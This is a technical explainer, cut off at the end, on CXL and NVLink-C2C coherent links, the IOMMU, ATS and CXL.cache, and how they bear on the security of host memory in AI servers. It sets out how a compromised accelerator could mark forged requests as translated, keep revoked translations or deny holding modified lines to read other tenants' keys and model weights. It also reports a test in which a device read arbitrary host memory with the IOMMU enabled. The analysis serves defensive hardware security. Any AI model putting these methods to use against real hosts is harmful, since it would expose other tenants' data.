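# Cache-coherent CPU-GPU links (CXL and NVLink-C2C) and the security of host memory

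## How devices reach host memory, and what cache coherence adds

A cache-coherent link between a CPU and a GPU lets each processor read, write and cache the other's memory while the hardware keeps the copies consistent. Compute Express Link (CXL) is an open standard for such links. It runs over the physical layer of PCI Express (PCIe), the usual expansion bus in servers. *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger, 2023) dates CXL's launch to March 2019, when Intel donated the first specification to an industry consortium. The CXL Consortium's *About CXL* lists version 4.0 as the current one. NVLink-C2C is NVIDIA's proprietary counterpart, a chip-to-chip link that joins the company's CPUs to its GPUs in modules it calls superchips.

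Engineers built these links for speed and easier programming, but the links also change how the host secures its memory. In the older arrangement, a device sends the host an address and the host determines which memory location it refers to. A coherent device works with addresses that the host has already translated.

### DMA and the IOMMU

Network cards, disks and GPUs constantly read and write the host's main memory. If the CPU copied every byte for them, it would have little time for anything else, so these devices use direct memory access (DMA). The driver, which is the software that controls a device, gives the device the address of a buffer, and the device reads or writes that buffer while the CPU does other work.

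A program uses virtual addresses, which have meaning only inside that program, while the memory system uses host physical addresses, which are the real locations. Page tables map virtual addresses to physical ones. For each page of memory, commonly 4 kilobytes, they give the physical location and the permissions to read or write. The CPU consults these tables whenever a program accesses memory, so the program cannot address a page that its tables leave out.

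A device that sends raw physical addresses faces no such limit. Attackers have exploited this by plugging hardware into a fast external port and reading memory directly, bypassing the operating system. The standard defence is the IOMMU (which Arm calls the SMMU), a unit between the devices and memory that translates and checks device addresses. In Intel's specification for its version, VT-d, the hardware intercepts each device access and uses that device's page tables to check whether the access is permitted and find the physical address. It identifies the device by a 16-bit identifier sent with each request.

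Suppose a network card is about to receive a packet. The operating system picks a free page and adds an entry to the card's IOMMU tables that maps device address 0x1000 to that page and allows writes. The card writes the packet to 0x1000, and the IOMMU redirects the write to the real page. If an attacker has taken over the card's firmware and tries 0x2000, the IOMMU finds no entry, blocks the request and can report a fault. The card never receives a physical address. Arm's *Learn the Architecture* (2023), a guide to the SMMU, states that "a device can only access pages mapped for DMA."

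A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can give one of them direct access to a device. This requires a second stage of address translation. The guest operating system controls the first stage, and the hypervisor controls the second, which converts what the guest treats as physical addresses into real ones. The guest can then program the device freely without reaching another virtual machine's memory.

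The protection an IOMMU provides depends on the host's configuration. Arm notes that when software has disabled the SMMU globally, transactions normally pass through with their addresses unchanged. The operating system can also share a process's entire address space with a device, instead of a few buffers, and the IOMMU then lets the device access any memory the process can.

### Caches and the four MESI states

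Main memory is slow compared with a processor core, so processors keep recently used data in caches. Data moves between caches and memory in blocks called cache lines. In CXL, these are 64 bytes long, so a 4-kilobyte page contains 64 of them.

Trouble starts when two caches hold the same line and one of them changes it. Coherence is the guarantee that all caches nonetheless see one current value for each line. CXL devices provide it with a common scheme called MESI, after the four states in which a cache can hold a line:

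- **Modified:** this cache has the only valid copy, and it is newer than the one in main memory.
- **Exclusive:** this cache has the only cached copy, and it matches main memory.
- **Shared:** other caches may hold the line too, and all copies match.
- **Invalid:** this cache has no usable copy.

Take a line that contains a counter with the value 5, which a CPU core and an accelerator use in turn.

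1. The core reads the counter. No other cache has the line, so the core's copy is exclusive and the accelerator's is invalid.
2. The accelerator reads it. Its request goes to the host, whose coherence hardware finds the core's copy and downgrades it. Both copies are now shared, and both contain 5.
3. The accelerator wants to add one. A shared copy is read-only, so it requests sole ownership. The host invalidates the core's copy and grants the accelerator exclusive state. The accelerator writes 6, which makes its copy modified. Main memory still contains 5.
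4. The core reads the counter again. Its own copy is invalid, so the host sends the accelerator a snoop, a message asking a cache to give up, share or report a line. The accelerator has to return the 6, and its copy drops to shared or invalid. The core gets 6.

No software took part in these steps, and the accelerator never communicated directly with the core's cache. Das Sharma and colleagues explain that earlier coherent links, such as those between CPU sockets, made every node run the same coherence algorithm, and that this complexity held back wide adoption. CXL puts the tracking in the host and leaves the device a small set of commands. Still, between steps 3 and 4 only the accelerator held the counter's correct value, and the host had to rely on the accelerator to return it.

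Step 4 has another consequence, which matters more for security. A coherent accelerator has to know the physical addresses of the memory it caches, whereas the network card in the earlier example never learned the physical address of its buffer. A snoop identifies its line by physical address, and according to Arm's guide, an SMMU cannot translate a physical address back to the virtual one that a device uses. A device that knows only virtual addresses could not find the line in its cache, so it cannot keep a fully coherent one. A coherent device instead fetches translations in advance, through a PCIe feature called Address Translation Services (ATS), and organises its cache by physical address.

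### Copying over PCIe and loading over a coherent link

When a PCIe device reads or writes host memory, the host keeps that access consistent with the CPU's caches at the moment it happens, so the device does not read stale data. PCIe access is still called "non-coherent" because once the data has reached the device, no hardware tracks that copy or updates it when the CPU changes the original. A PCIe device therefore cannot usefully cache host memory.

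Das Sharma and colleagues write that, without cache coherence, programmers move an entire data structure to the accelerator, use software to stop the CPU and the accelerator from working on it at once, and then move it back. This works well enough for a stream of network packets, but poorly for a large structure when the accelerator needs only scattered parts of it or when both processors update it together.

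NVIDIA draws the same contrast for its own GPUs. In a server that connects a Hopper GPU over PCIe, without ATS, the CPU and GPU keep separate page tables for each process. If a GPU thread accesses memory from the system's ordinary allocator and the GPU's table has no entry for it, the thread fails. On Grace Hopper, the first NVIDIA superchip with a CPU and a GPU, the two processors share one page table per process. GPU threads can therefore access all the memory that the process has allocated through the system, including the heap, the CPU threads' stacks, global variables, memory-mapped files and memory shared between processes.

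According to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), the CPU and GPU in Grace Hopper access each other's memory one cache line at a time (128 bytes on the GPU side and 64 on the CPU side), and the accessing processor caches the data automatically. Only the needed lines therefore have to cross the link.

AI systems use host memory mainly because GPU memory, though fast, is too small for large models. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) take about 140 GB, but the Grace Hopper GPU used in the paper has 96 GB. Each customer gets even less memory when a cloud operator divides the GPU using Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's hardware partitioning. With seven partitions, each has 12 GB.

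Many models also sit idle most of the time. In a three-week production trace from Alibaba that covers 89 models, the median active model received no requests in 96% of the observed hours. Reserving GPU memory for such models wastes it, and loading them on demand is slow. C2CServe keeps the weights in CPU memory, and the GPU's programs read them there without first copying them into GPU memory. On Grace Hopper, this cut the delay in starting an idle model by up to 7.1 times compared with existing on-demand serving systems.

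Inference produces a second large object, the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed so it need not recompute them. Long documents make the cache large, and operators move it to CPU memory. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) identifies the CPU-GPU link as the bottleneck, and its analysis finds that data movement still limits question answering about documents even with NVLink-C2C. Training has a similar problem, and software written for PCIe servers does not automatically benefit from the new hardware. *SuperOffload* (2025) reports that the Hopper GPU sat idle for 40–50% of each training step under ZeRO-Offload, an older scheme for moving training work and data to the CPU.

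A shared address space also does not make all memory equally fast. In *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) ran the same simple streaming test on data in GPU memory and in CPU memory. The GPU processed 3,963 GB/s from its own memory and 304 GB/s from the CPU's, a factor of 13. For that reason, the system software sometimes moves data. Using the same pointer may lead to a coherent read across the link, or it may cause the software to move the whole page into GPU memory, and the two have different security properties.

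### The hardware

CXL consists of three protocols that share one physical connection. CXL.io is essentially PCIe, and handles device discovery, ordinary DMA and address translation. CXL.cache lets a device cache host memory. CXL.mem lets the host use a device's memory as its own. The standard sorts devices into three types by the protocols they implement. NVIDIA's superchips use NVLink-C2C instead.

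| Hardware | What it is | Protocols or link | Caches host memory? | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXL Type 1 | Accelerator without exposed memory, such as a smart network card | CXL.io, CXL.cache | Yes | Host's only | Das Sharma and colleagues |
| CXL Type 2 | Accelerator with exposed memory, such as a GPU | CXL.io, CXL.cache, CXL.mem | Yes | Host's and device's | Das Sharma and colleagues |
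| CXL Type 3 | Memory expander | CXL.io, CXL.mem | No | Adds to the host's | Das Sharma and colleagues |
| Grace Hopper (GH200) | One Grace CPU, one Hopper GPU | NVLink-C2C | Yes | CPU up to 480 GB; GPU up to 144 GB | NVIDIA |
| Grace Blackwell (GB200) | One Grace CPU, two B200 GPUs | NVLink-C2C | Yes | About 185 GiB usable per GPU | Graddon and colleagues |
| Vera Rubin | One Vera CPU, two Rubin GPUs | NVLink-C2C | Yes | CPU up to 1.5 TB; GPUs 576 GB in total | NVIDIA |

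NVIDIA's specification table for Vera Rubin lists the link's speed but not whether it is coherent. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the link as coherent.

The hardware in the CXL rows and the NVIDIA rows differs in maturity. For *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems*, Wang, Mahar and colleagues (2024) tested several coherent machines. The finished CXL chips they obtained from vendors were all memory expanders, which cannot cache host memory. For Types 1 and 2, they programmed their own devices on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. Grace Hopper was a commercial product, which they used remotely. They also tested AMD's MI300A, whose CPU and GPU share a single pool of memory over AMD's own coherent link.

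### What is at stake in host memory

An AI server's host memory contains several things worth stealing or altering. Model weights are the most obvious, since anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, and designs like C2CServe put many models' weights in host memory at once. Encryption keys and login credentials are far smaller. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, half of one CXL cache line, so a single read of the right address can be enough to steal it. Host memory also holds other tenants' prompts and documents, and the KV caches computed from them.

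Attackers target the operating system kernel mainly to write to its memory, because changing that memory can let them take over the machine. The IOMMU's page tables are also in host memory, so a device able to overwrite them could remove its own restrictions.

A malicious program running on an uncompromised GPU still has to go through its process's page table. But an attacker who controls the GPU itself, through its firmware or a hardware flaw, may be able to send physical addresses that didn't come from any page table. The host can detect this only if it checks those addresses, and coherent traffic may not undergo such checks. Das Sharma and colleagues attribute part of CXL.cache's low latency to avoiding the overheads of the PCIe path, and they list "access rights checks" among those overheads.

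What does a malicious or compromised accelerator gain from being able to cache host memory by physical address? How much of that do the CXL security specifications and newer host-side checks remove? Which of these protections has anyone shown to work on real machines, given that many exist only in a specification or an announcement?

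## Address translation for devices: ATS and the SMMU

Address Translation Services (ATS), the PCIe feature that supplies a coherent accelerator with physical addresses, predates CXL and was originally designed to improve performance. An IOMMU caches recently used translations in a small translation lookaside buffer (TLB), and when many devices share an IOMMU, they compete for space in the TLB. With ATS, each device keeps its own copies of the translations it uses and can fetch them in advance. Arm's specification for SMMUv3, the third version of its IOMMU architecture, lists reduced contention and lower latency as the reasons for ATS. The drawback is that the host checks an address when it provides the translation, which may be long before the device uses it.

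### From translation request to translated request

Every PCIe memory request has a field for its address type. An untranslated request contains an address that the IOMMU still has to look up. A translation request fetches a physical address without transferring data. A translated request contains a physical address, and the IOMMU normally forwards the request unchanged.

Suppose a process shares a buffer with an accelerator. The buffer occupies one page at virtual address 0x4000, and the page tables map that page to host physical address 0x7A3C2000 with read and write permission. The accelerator needs the data at 0x4040.

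1. The accelerator looks in its address translation cache (ATC), the device's own equivalent of a TLB, and finds no entry for the page.
2. It sends a translation request for 0x4000, which also indicates whether it intends to write. The request can include a process identifier of up to 20 bits, the PASID, so that one device can work for many processes with separate page tables.
3. The root complex, which connects the host to its PCIe devices, forwards the request to the IOMMU. The IOMMU finds the mapping in its TLB or walks the page tables in memory.
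4. The IOMMU replies with 0x7A3C2000 and the permissions. These can be narrower than the device requested: for a read-only page, a request to read and write yields permission to read.
5. The accelerator stores the reply in its ATC.
6. It adds the offset within the page, 0x40, and sends a translated read to 0x7A3C2040. The IOMMU lets it through without a second look at the page tables.

The accelerator can now reach any of the page's 64 cache lines by repeating step 6, until the host changes the mapping.

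The host logs less about a failed lookup than about a blocked DMA request. If the page tables have no valid entry for the address, the SMMU replies without granting read or write access and records no fault. A device could therefore test which virtual addresses a process uses without filling the host's fault log. A device that legitimately needs a missing page can use a companion feature, the Page Request Interface, to have the operating system bring the page into memory, and then try again.

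The host also cannot track exactly how the device uses a page. Operating systems keep flags in the page tables that show which pages a program has used or changed. An SMMU that maintains these flags has to update them when the device requests a translation, because it normally does not process the later accesses. It marks a page as changed when it grants permission to write, even if the device never writes to the page.

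The remaining rules apply to the device, which must not write to a page for which it received only read permission. According to Cadence, a company that makes chip-design tools, each ATC entry must also come from a reply to a translation request by that device.

### Invalidation when a mapping changes

A stored translation becomes dangerous once the operating system reassigns the physical page. On Arm systems, one CPU core can broadcast an instruction that quickly discards the old translation from the cores sharing its page tables. These broadcasts may also clear entries in the SMMU's TLB, but they do not reach PCIe devices. Software has to clear the device's cache separately and perform the steps in the correct order.

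To reuse page 0x7A3C2000, the operating system first removes the entry for 0x4000 from the page tables. It then clears the old translation from the SMMU's TLB and waits for that to finish before commanding the SMMU to send an invalidation request to the accelerator. If the SMMU sent this request before its TLB was cleared, the accelerator could discard its copy, request the translation again and receive the old one from the TLB.

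The accelerator deletes its cached translation and returns a completion message. Accesses it made with the old translation must take effect before the invalidation completes, so that no late write changes the page after it has been reassigned. When the completion message arrives, the operating system can reuse the page.

An FPGA shows most clearly how far this depends on the device, because the customer designs the circuit behind the PCIe interface. Intel's *F-Tile Avalon Streaming IP for PCI Express User Guide* explains that a device function with an ATC can send reads with either translated or untranslated addresses. Intel's guide to the related R-Tile interface instructs designers to clear the ATC when an invalidation request arrives, after which the "user application" generates the completion message. The customer's circuit therefore both clears the entry and reports that it has done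 so, in a message that contains no proof that the entry is gone.

If a device never replies to an invalidation request, Arm's specification strongly recommends that the root complex isolate the device where it can, and that the software waiting for the invalidation receive an error so that it does not reuse the page. The specification gives much less protection against a wrong reply. If the device returns the standard PCIe response for an unsupported request, the invalidation command completes without an error in the SMMU, even though the device may still hold the translation.

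### A dishonest device

Suppose an attacker controls the accelerator and another tenant's encryption key is at host physical address 0x12345000. The accelerator's page tables still map only the buffer.

The attacker can first send an untranslated read for 0x12345000. The SMMU treats the number as a virtual address, finds no entry in the accelerator's page tables and aborts the read. A translation request for the same number also fails, because the reply grants no access.

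The attacker then changes the address type to "translated" and sends the read again. If the host allows this device to use ordinary ATS, the SMMU forwards the read to physical address 0x12345000, and the accelerator receives the key. The legitimate read of 0x7A3C2040 and the forged one have the same format, and neither shows whether its address came from an earlier translation reply. Under ordinary ATS, the SMMU has no list of its replies to check the address against. The attacker doesn't need to know where the key is, because the accelerator can read memory page by page and search the contents.

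Forging an address is the crudest form of this attack. The accelerator could also obtain read permission for a page and then send a translated write to it. Or it could acknowledge the invalidation of 0x7A3C2000 but keep the translation, and continue reading the page after the operating system has given that page to another process. In that case, the address is not forged, because the host issued it to the accelerator earlier.

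Arm's specification warns that ATS "could be a security issue" with untrusted, subverted or non-compliant devices. Its example is a custom FPGA device that marks requests as translated even though the translation tables never granted it access.

One check always remains, on the size of the address. The address field is 64 bits wide, but a processor's physical addresses are shorter. When a translated request contains an address that is too long, Arm lets the chip's designer choose whether to abort the request without recording a fault or to cut off the excess bits and continue. The check does little here because the address 0x12345000 is within any server's range.

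### Stream table entries and the settings for ATS

SMMUv3 keeps its configuration for each device in a stream table in memory, and uses a PCIe device's identifier to select an entry. In Arm's specification, *Chapter 5 Data structure formats* defines these 64-byte entries. Each contains a valid bit, pointers to the page tables, and a field that determines whether the SMMU blocks all of the device's traffic, passes it without translation, or applies the first stage of translation, the second, or both.

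Two settings govern ATS. EATS, a two-bit field in each stream table entry, determines whether and in what form the device may use ATS. ATSCHK, a single bit for the whole SMMU (strictly, one for each of the processor's security states), determines whether the SMMU checks a device's entry before accepting a translated request.

The SMMU always checks translation requests against EATS, but it checks translated requests only if ATSCHK is on. With ATSCHK off, a device whose entry refuses ATS cannot obtain translations, but the SMMU still forwards requests that the device falsely marks as translated. An administrator could therefore wrongly assume that refusing ATS for a device prevents this attack.

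With ATSCHK on, the four values of EATS have these effects in the example:

| EATS value | Device receives | Forged read of 0x12345000 | Work for each translated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00: ATS refused | A refusal | SMMU aborts it and records an event | None: the device has to send untranslated requests, which the SMMU translates |
| 01: full ATS | Host physical address | Succeeds | Lookup of the stream table entry |
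| 10: split-stage ATS | Intermediate address | SMMU translates the address again, so the read cannot leave the device's own virtual machine | Entry lookup and second-stage translation |
| 11: full ATS with a device permission table | Host physical address | SMMU aborts it unless the table allows this device to access the page | Entry lookup and permission lookup |

As the second row shows, under full ATS, ATSCHK checks only whether the host allows the device to send translated requests, not whether the host ever gave the device that address. The setting is still useful against a network card that should not be using ATS but whose compromised firmware starts marking its requests as translated. It does not protect against an accelerator that needs ATS for its normal work.

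Arm notes in its specification that a chip might perform the check much faster than a full translation, and so keep a performance advantage from ATS, but it gives no timings. For devices that belong to a Realm, Arm's term for a confidential virtual machine, ATSCHK is always on.

Switching off the SMMU usually lets ordinary DMA through unchecked, but the SMMU then aborts translated requests. If only a single device's entry selects no translation, ordinary DMA from that device also passes and ATS stops working for it, whatever EATS contains.

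Intel and AMD have similar controls for each device. On Intel's IOMMU, one such control is the device-TLB enable bit (DTE); Intel calls the ATC a "device TLB". In *PCI*, a message to a Linux mailing list, the Intel engineer Liu (2026) asked whether rejecting translated requests in hardware was enough to block a device, or whether software should also clear DTE and turn off ATS at the device. The kernel developer Jason Gunthorpe replied that the existing behaviour seemed secure enough, though software ought to turn off ATS at the device before the hardware starts rejecting its requests. On AMD's IOMMU, each device-table entry includes a bit that enables ATS for that device. These bits control whether a device may use ATS at all but, like EATS value 01, do not distinguish addresses that were issued to the device from ones it invented.

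### Split-stage ATS and intermediate addresses

Split-stage ATS, the third row of the table, does not give the device the physical address. It relies on the second stage of translation, which the hypervisor controls.

Suppose the buffer belongs to a program in a virtual machine. The guest operating system maps virtual address 0x4000 to the intermediate address 0x9000, which the guest uses as a physical address. The hypervisor maps 0x9000 to the actual physical address, 0x7A3C2000. Under full ATS, the SMMU performs both stages and returns 0x7A3C2000. Under split-stage ATS, it returns 0x9000. When the accelerator later sends a translated read to 0x9040, the SMMU applies the hypervisor's stage to reach 0x7A3C2040. Arm's *Chapter 13 Attribute Transformation* presents split-stage ATS as a way to increase isolation for devices that are not trusted to use physical addresses directly.

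A forged read of 0x12345000 can no longer reach the other tenant's key, because the SMMU now treats the number as an intermediate address. If the hypervisor has given the virtual machine no memory at that address, the SMMU aborts the read and records the fault, as it would for ordinary DMA. If the virtual machine has memory there, the accelerator reads that memory, which belongs to the same tenant.

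The protection is weaker within the virtual machine because the SMMU doesn't repeat the first stage. The accelerator can therefore use any intermediate address the hypervisor has mapped, including those of the guest's kernel and of programs that never shared anything with the accelerator. The hypervisor's mappings give a cloud operator the separation it needs between customers, but they do little to protect a customer's own operating system from the accelerator.

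The extra cost follows from the structure of the tables. With four-level page tables, a single-stage walk takes four memory reads. In a two-stage walk, each of the guest's four table entries is itself at an intermediate address, so the SMMU needs four reads to locate it and one to read it, which makes 20. Translating the final address takes four more:

4 × (4 + 1) + 4 = 24 reads.

Split-stage ATS performs the long walk once, at the translation request, and stores the first-stage result in the device. Each later access needs at most the four reads of the second stage, and none if the SMMU's TLB already has the translation. Full ATS avoids these reads entirely. These read counts are worst cases and don't translate directly into delay, since caches serve most lookups in practice. An operator with a trusted device would still have reason to choose full ATS, because split-stage ATS makes every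 access depend on the SMMU's TLB again, and ATS was meant to reduce that dependence.

Arm makes split-stage mode optional, so not every SMMU offers it. It works only with both translation stages active and ATSCHK on. A mode change can leave addresses from the old mode in the accelerator's cache. If the hypervisor switched directly from split-stage to full ATS, a leftover entry for 0x9000 would send the accelerator to host physical page 0x9000, whatever is stored there. Arm therefore requires software to turn off ATS at the device, clear the device's cache and wait for earlier requests to finish. Software then sets EATS to 00 and removes cached copies of the old stream table entry before it selects the new mode.

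### Why CXL.cache depends on ATS

An ordinary PCIe device can work without ATS. If the host doesn't provide translations, the device sends untranslated requests and the IOMMU translates each one, perhaps more slowly. A device using CXL.cache has no such fallback, because all addresses in CXL's cache and memory protocols are host physical addresses (Blankenship, *CXL 1.1 Protocol Extensions*, CXL Consortium presentation, 2020). CXL.cache has no message for requesting these addresses, so the device has to get them another way.

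CXL.io, the PCIe-style part of the link, provides that message. The CXL Consortium's *CXL 1.0 Specification* (March 2019) required every device to support CXL.io, partly so that devices could look up host physical addresses. Section 3.2.5.13 of CXL 4.0, quoted in the Linux kernel patch *PCI* (Chen, 2026), requires a device to obtain the host physical address through an ATS request on CXL.io before it can send requests on CXL.cache. In the example, the accelerator would send its translation request for 0x4000 on CXL.io, receive 0x7A3C2000, and then request the line at 0x7A3C2040 on CXL.cache. Arm therefore requires any SMMU intended for Type 1 or Type 2 CXL devices to support ATS.

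CXL adds two bits to ATS messages. The bit in the request identifies the sender as a CXL device. The bit in the reply restricts the device to CXL.io for that page, so it may not cache the page's contents through CXL.cache. The SMMU sets this restriction for any page that is not ordinary cacheable, shareable memory. For example, it restricts pages that hold a device's control registers, because a cached copy of a status register would soon be wrong.

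This dependence on ATS is a problem when an operating system sets a device to bypass translation, because an SMMU entry that selects full bypass also refuses ATS. Arm's rules allow software to instead keep first-stage translation enabled in the entry but let requests without a process identifier skip it. If the second stage is off, the SMMU answers each such translation request by returning the address unchanged, with read and write permission. One reply may cover the SMMU's entire physical address range. Gunthorpe (2026) confirms in *iommu/arm-smmu-v3* that this arrangement still needs a valid pointer to a table of context descriptors, the structures that normally locate the first-stage page tables. A device configured this way has permission to access all of host memory while following every ATS rule.

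Split-stage ATS would contain a dishonest device, but it cannot be used with CXL.cache. If the accelerator received 0x9000 and requested the line at 0x9040 on CXL.cache, the host would treat 0x9040 as a physical address and return the wrong line. Translating incoming requests would not be enough, because snoops also use physical addresses. A snoop for 0x7A3C2040 would not match a line that the accelerator had cached under 0x9040.

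Under Arm's specification, selecting split-stage ATS for a device that sends CXL.cache requests is a software error, but the SMMU records no event when this happens. When such a device requests a translation, the SMMU returns the reply that restricts it to CXL.io. An accelerator that obeys this reply accesses the page by ordinary DMA, where the second stage still applies, and does not cache it. In *CXL Cache (safe) support*, a talk to Linux developers, AMD engineer Lucero (2025) describes a similar dilemma for devices that a hypervisor assigns to a virtual machine. Lucero calls using the IOMMU "safe but counterproductive" for CXL, and ATS "not enough" because the device is not trusted.

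Disabling ATS for an accelerator may not stop its CXL.cache requests. Arm permits an SMMU to leave these requests unchecked against EATS, even when ATSCHK is on. If EATS is 00 in the accelerator's entry, such an SMMU will refuse the accelerator's translation requests and abort its translated requests on CXL.io, but will not stop a CXL.cache request for 0x12345000. An accelerator that follows the protocol cannot use CXL.cache without ATS because it has no other source of addresses, but an attacker who controls the accelerator can make up addresses.

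## How CXL.cache works and what tests on hardware found

A made-up physical address helps an attacker only if the host acts on it, which depends partly on the CXL.cache protocol and partly on the processor that implements it. The protocol's messages keep caches consistent and contain very little that a host could use to check a device's permissions. In tests that a student at the University of Lübeck published in December 2025, an Intel server gave a CXL device whatever memory the device requested.

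### Channels and requests

CXL.cache has six channels, with one each for requests, responses and data in each direction. A device asks for cache lines on its request channel, and the host sends snoops on the host's request channel. The response channels carry the replies, and the data channels carry the contents of the lines, 64 bytes at a time.

The channels work independently because linking them could cause deadlock. The host may have to snoop other caches before it can grant a request. If the snoop replies had to queue behind new requests for the same line, neither could proceed.

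The host alone tracks which cache holds which line, and it has limited space for these records. Lucero describes a setup check in which the device advertises its cache size and the host enables CXL.cache only if its tracking structure can cover that size. A rogue device could still request more lines than it declared, and the host might then take lines away from a well-behaved device to make room. Lucero concludes that if the hardware doesn't limit each device, software can allow only one CXL.cache device per tracking structure.

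Version 1.1 of the CXL Consortium's *Compute Express Link Specification* (2019) defines a device's request as 79 bits long. The physical address takes up 46 bits, enough to select any 64-byte line in 4 pebibytes of memory. Five bits give the type of request, and 12 hold a tag that the device uses to match replies to requests. One bit marks the request as valid, one is a hint about caching, and 14 have no assigned use.

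No field in a CXL.cache request indicates which process the device is working for, the permissions it has, or whether the address came from an ATS reply. Unless the host has kept its own records, it can judge the request only by its address, its type and the link it arrived on.

The specification allows a host to answer a read with an error and data that is all ones. One cause it mentions is an address region "the device was not allowed to access", but the security chapter is an empty placeholder in this version.

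CXL 1.1 defines 15 types of request. These seven cover most of what a caching accelerator does:

| Request | Purpose | Who sends the data | Device's copy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RdCurr | Read the current contents once | Host | None |
| RdShared | Get a read-only copy | Host | Shared |
| RdOwn | Get a copy that the device may change | Host | Exclusive or modified |
| RdOwnNoData | Get sole ownership without the contents | Nobody | Exclusive |
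| ItoMWr | Overwrite a whole line in the host | Device | None |
| CleanEvict | Give up an unchanged line | Device, if the host wants it | None |
| DirtyEvict | Give up a changed line | Device | None |

RdCurr matters most for the hardware tests. It returns the latest contents of a line, even if they exist only in some core's cache, and under the specification it leaves the state of every cache unchanged. The host doesn't need to record the device's read.

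### A read and a write, step by step

Suppose a CPU core has just changed the line at 0x7A3C2040, and the accelerator from the earlier examples needs to keep a read-only copy of it. The accelerator already has the line's physical address.

1. The accelerator reserves space for 64 bytes and sends RdShared with the address and a tag.
2. The host finds that the core holds the line in modified state. Using the processor's internal protocol, it obtains the new contents and downgrades the core's copy to shared. If another CXL device had held the changed line, the host would have sent that device a snoop.
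3. The host sends the 64 bytes on its data channel. On its response channel it sends a global observation (GO) message, which tells the accelerator to hold the line in shared state. Both messages carry the accelerator's tag.
4. The two messages can arrive in either order. The accelerator may use the data immediately, but only the GO message tells it whether it may keep the line. Once it has both, the request is complete and it can reuse the tag.

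When the accelerator has computed a result that fills the whole cache line, it doesn't need the old contents, so it sends ItoMWr.

1. The accelerator sends the request with the address but no data.
2. The host invalidates all other copies of the line.
3. The host replies with a message that combines GO with a WritePull, the instruction to send the data.
4. The accelerator sends the 64 bytes and keeps no copy. The host now has the only valid version.

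The accelerator would instead use RdOwn for a line it is likely to update many times. It could then change its copy without contacting the host, and would eventually send DirtyEvict to return the line.

CXL.cache has three kinds of snoop. SnpData usually follows a read elsewhere in the system, and the device must downgrade its copy to shared or give it up. SnpInv usually follows a write, and the device must give up its copy. SnpCur fetches the line's current contents for another device's RdCurr and lets the device keep its copy unchanged. In all three cases, the device must return the new data if it has changed the line.

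If the device replies that it does not have a cache line, the specification lets the host assume that this is true, and the host cannot look inside the device's cache to check. A malicious device could therefore keep a modified line and deny having it, and the CPU would continue with the old value from memory.

### What the formal model proved

The specification states these rules in English, so it can contain ambiguities that chip designers resolve differently. In *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence*, Tan, Donaldson and Wickerson (2025) turned the rules into a mathematical model and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They used CXL 3.1, a later version than the one in the Lübeck tests. Their model has a host, two devices and one memory location, with 68 rules for how the system can move from one state to the next.

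Tan and colleagues proved that if one device has write access to the location, the other can neither read nor write its own copy. This property was too weak for a step-by-step proof, because some imaginable states satisfy it but lead to a violation one step later. They therefore built a stronger condition with 796 parts and showed that each rule preserves every part. The proof required more than 53,000 lemmas and about one person-year of work.

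The model also shows why some of the protocol's restrictions are necessary. One rule forbids a snoop to overtake an earlier GO message for the same line. Without it, the following could happen:

1. Device B asks to read a line, and the host sends it the data and a GO message.
2. Device A asks to write the same line, and the host sends B a snoop to invalidate its copy.
3. The snoop reaches B before the GO message does. B has no copy yet and says so.
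4. The host grants A write access.
5. B receives the delayed GO message and data, and now holds a supposedly valid copy while A changes the line.

Building the model exposed five passages in the standard that needed correction or could be improved. The engineers who lead the protocol's drafting accepted four of the proposed changes, and the fifth, an optimisation, was still under discussion.

The proof has limits that matter for security. It does not show that a read always returns the most recently written value, which is the other half of coherence. Tan and colleagues leave that to future work. The proof also omits RdCurr and ItoMWr, the two requests the hardware tests relied on most. Most importantly, both devices in the model follow the protocol. One of the 796 conditions is that a device that reports invalidating a line has done so, but a device with malicious firmware could violate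 this condition.

Even a complete proof of coherence would not show that a device may access only the memory assigned to it. For example, if the attacker's accelerator sends RdOwn for the line at 0x12345000, which holds another tenant's encryption key, a coherent host invalidates the tenant's copy, delivers the key and records the accelerator as the sole owner. The caches never disagree about the line's value. Coherence governs only how many caches may hold a line and in what state, so restricting who may request the line requires access control.

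### The Lübeck test machine

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present *Cohet*, a framework for sharing memory between CPUs and accelerators. They write that CXL accelerators remain largely confined to FPGA test systems. Their results give manufacturers a reason to move beyond those systems, since CXL.cache had 68% lower latency than DMA and 14.4 times the bandwidth for transfers of a single cache line.

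The most detailed security tests come from a bachelor's thesis at the University of Lübeck, *Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.cache protocol* (Dörfling, 2025). Dörfling used a server with a 16-core Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y, a fifth-generation Xeon that supports CXL 1.1, and an accelerator card with an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA, configured as a Type 1 device. He originally planned to test whether one cloud customer could use such a card to spy on another through the CPU's caches.

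Intel supplies a CXL controller for this FPGA, but its source code is encrypted and its user guide is available only under a non-disclosure agreement. Dörfling extracted the decryption keys from Intel's design software and read the code. Dörfling could therefore identify which CXL.cache request each of the FPGA's commands produced, which would not have been possible from timing alone.

The controller also restricted the experiments. It answers the host's snoops internally, so the custom circuit on the FPGA never received them. It doesn't implement CLFlush, a request to remove a line from the host's caches, and it offers no way to send RdAny, a read request that lets the host return a line in any state. Dörfling didn't have time to modify the controller. An attacker who designed one from scratch would not have these restrictions.

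### Host memory readable with the IOMMU on

The FPGA could access arbitrary host memory even with the IOMMU on and Linux's strict mode selected. Linux had assigned the card to an IOMMU group, so it treated the card as a device under the IOMMU's control. Strict mode makes Linux remove old translations from the IOMMU immediately instead of in batches, so it has no effect on requests that never reach the IOMMU's page tables.

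The host was operating normally when it used the physical address in each request without checking that the device had first obtained that address through ATS.

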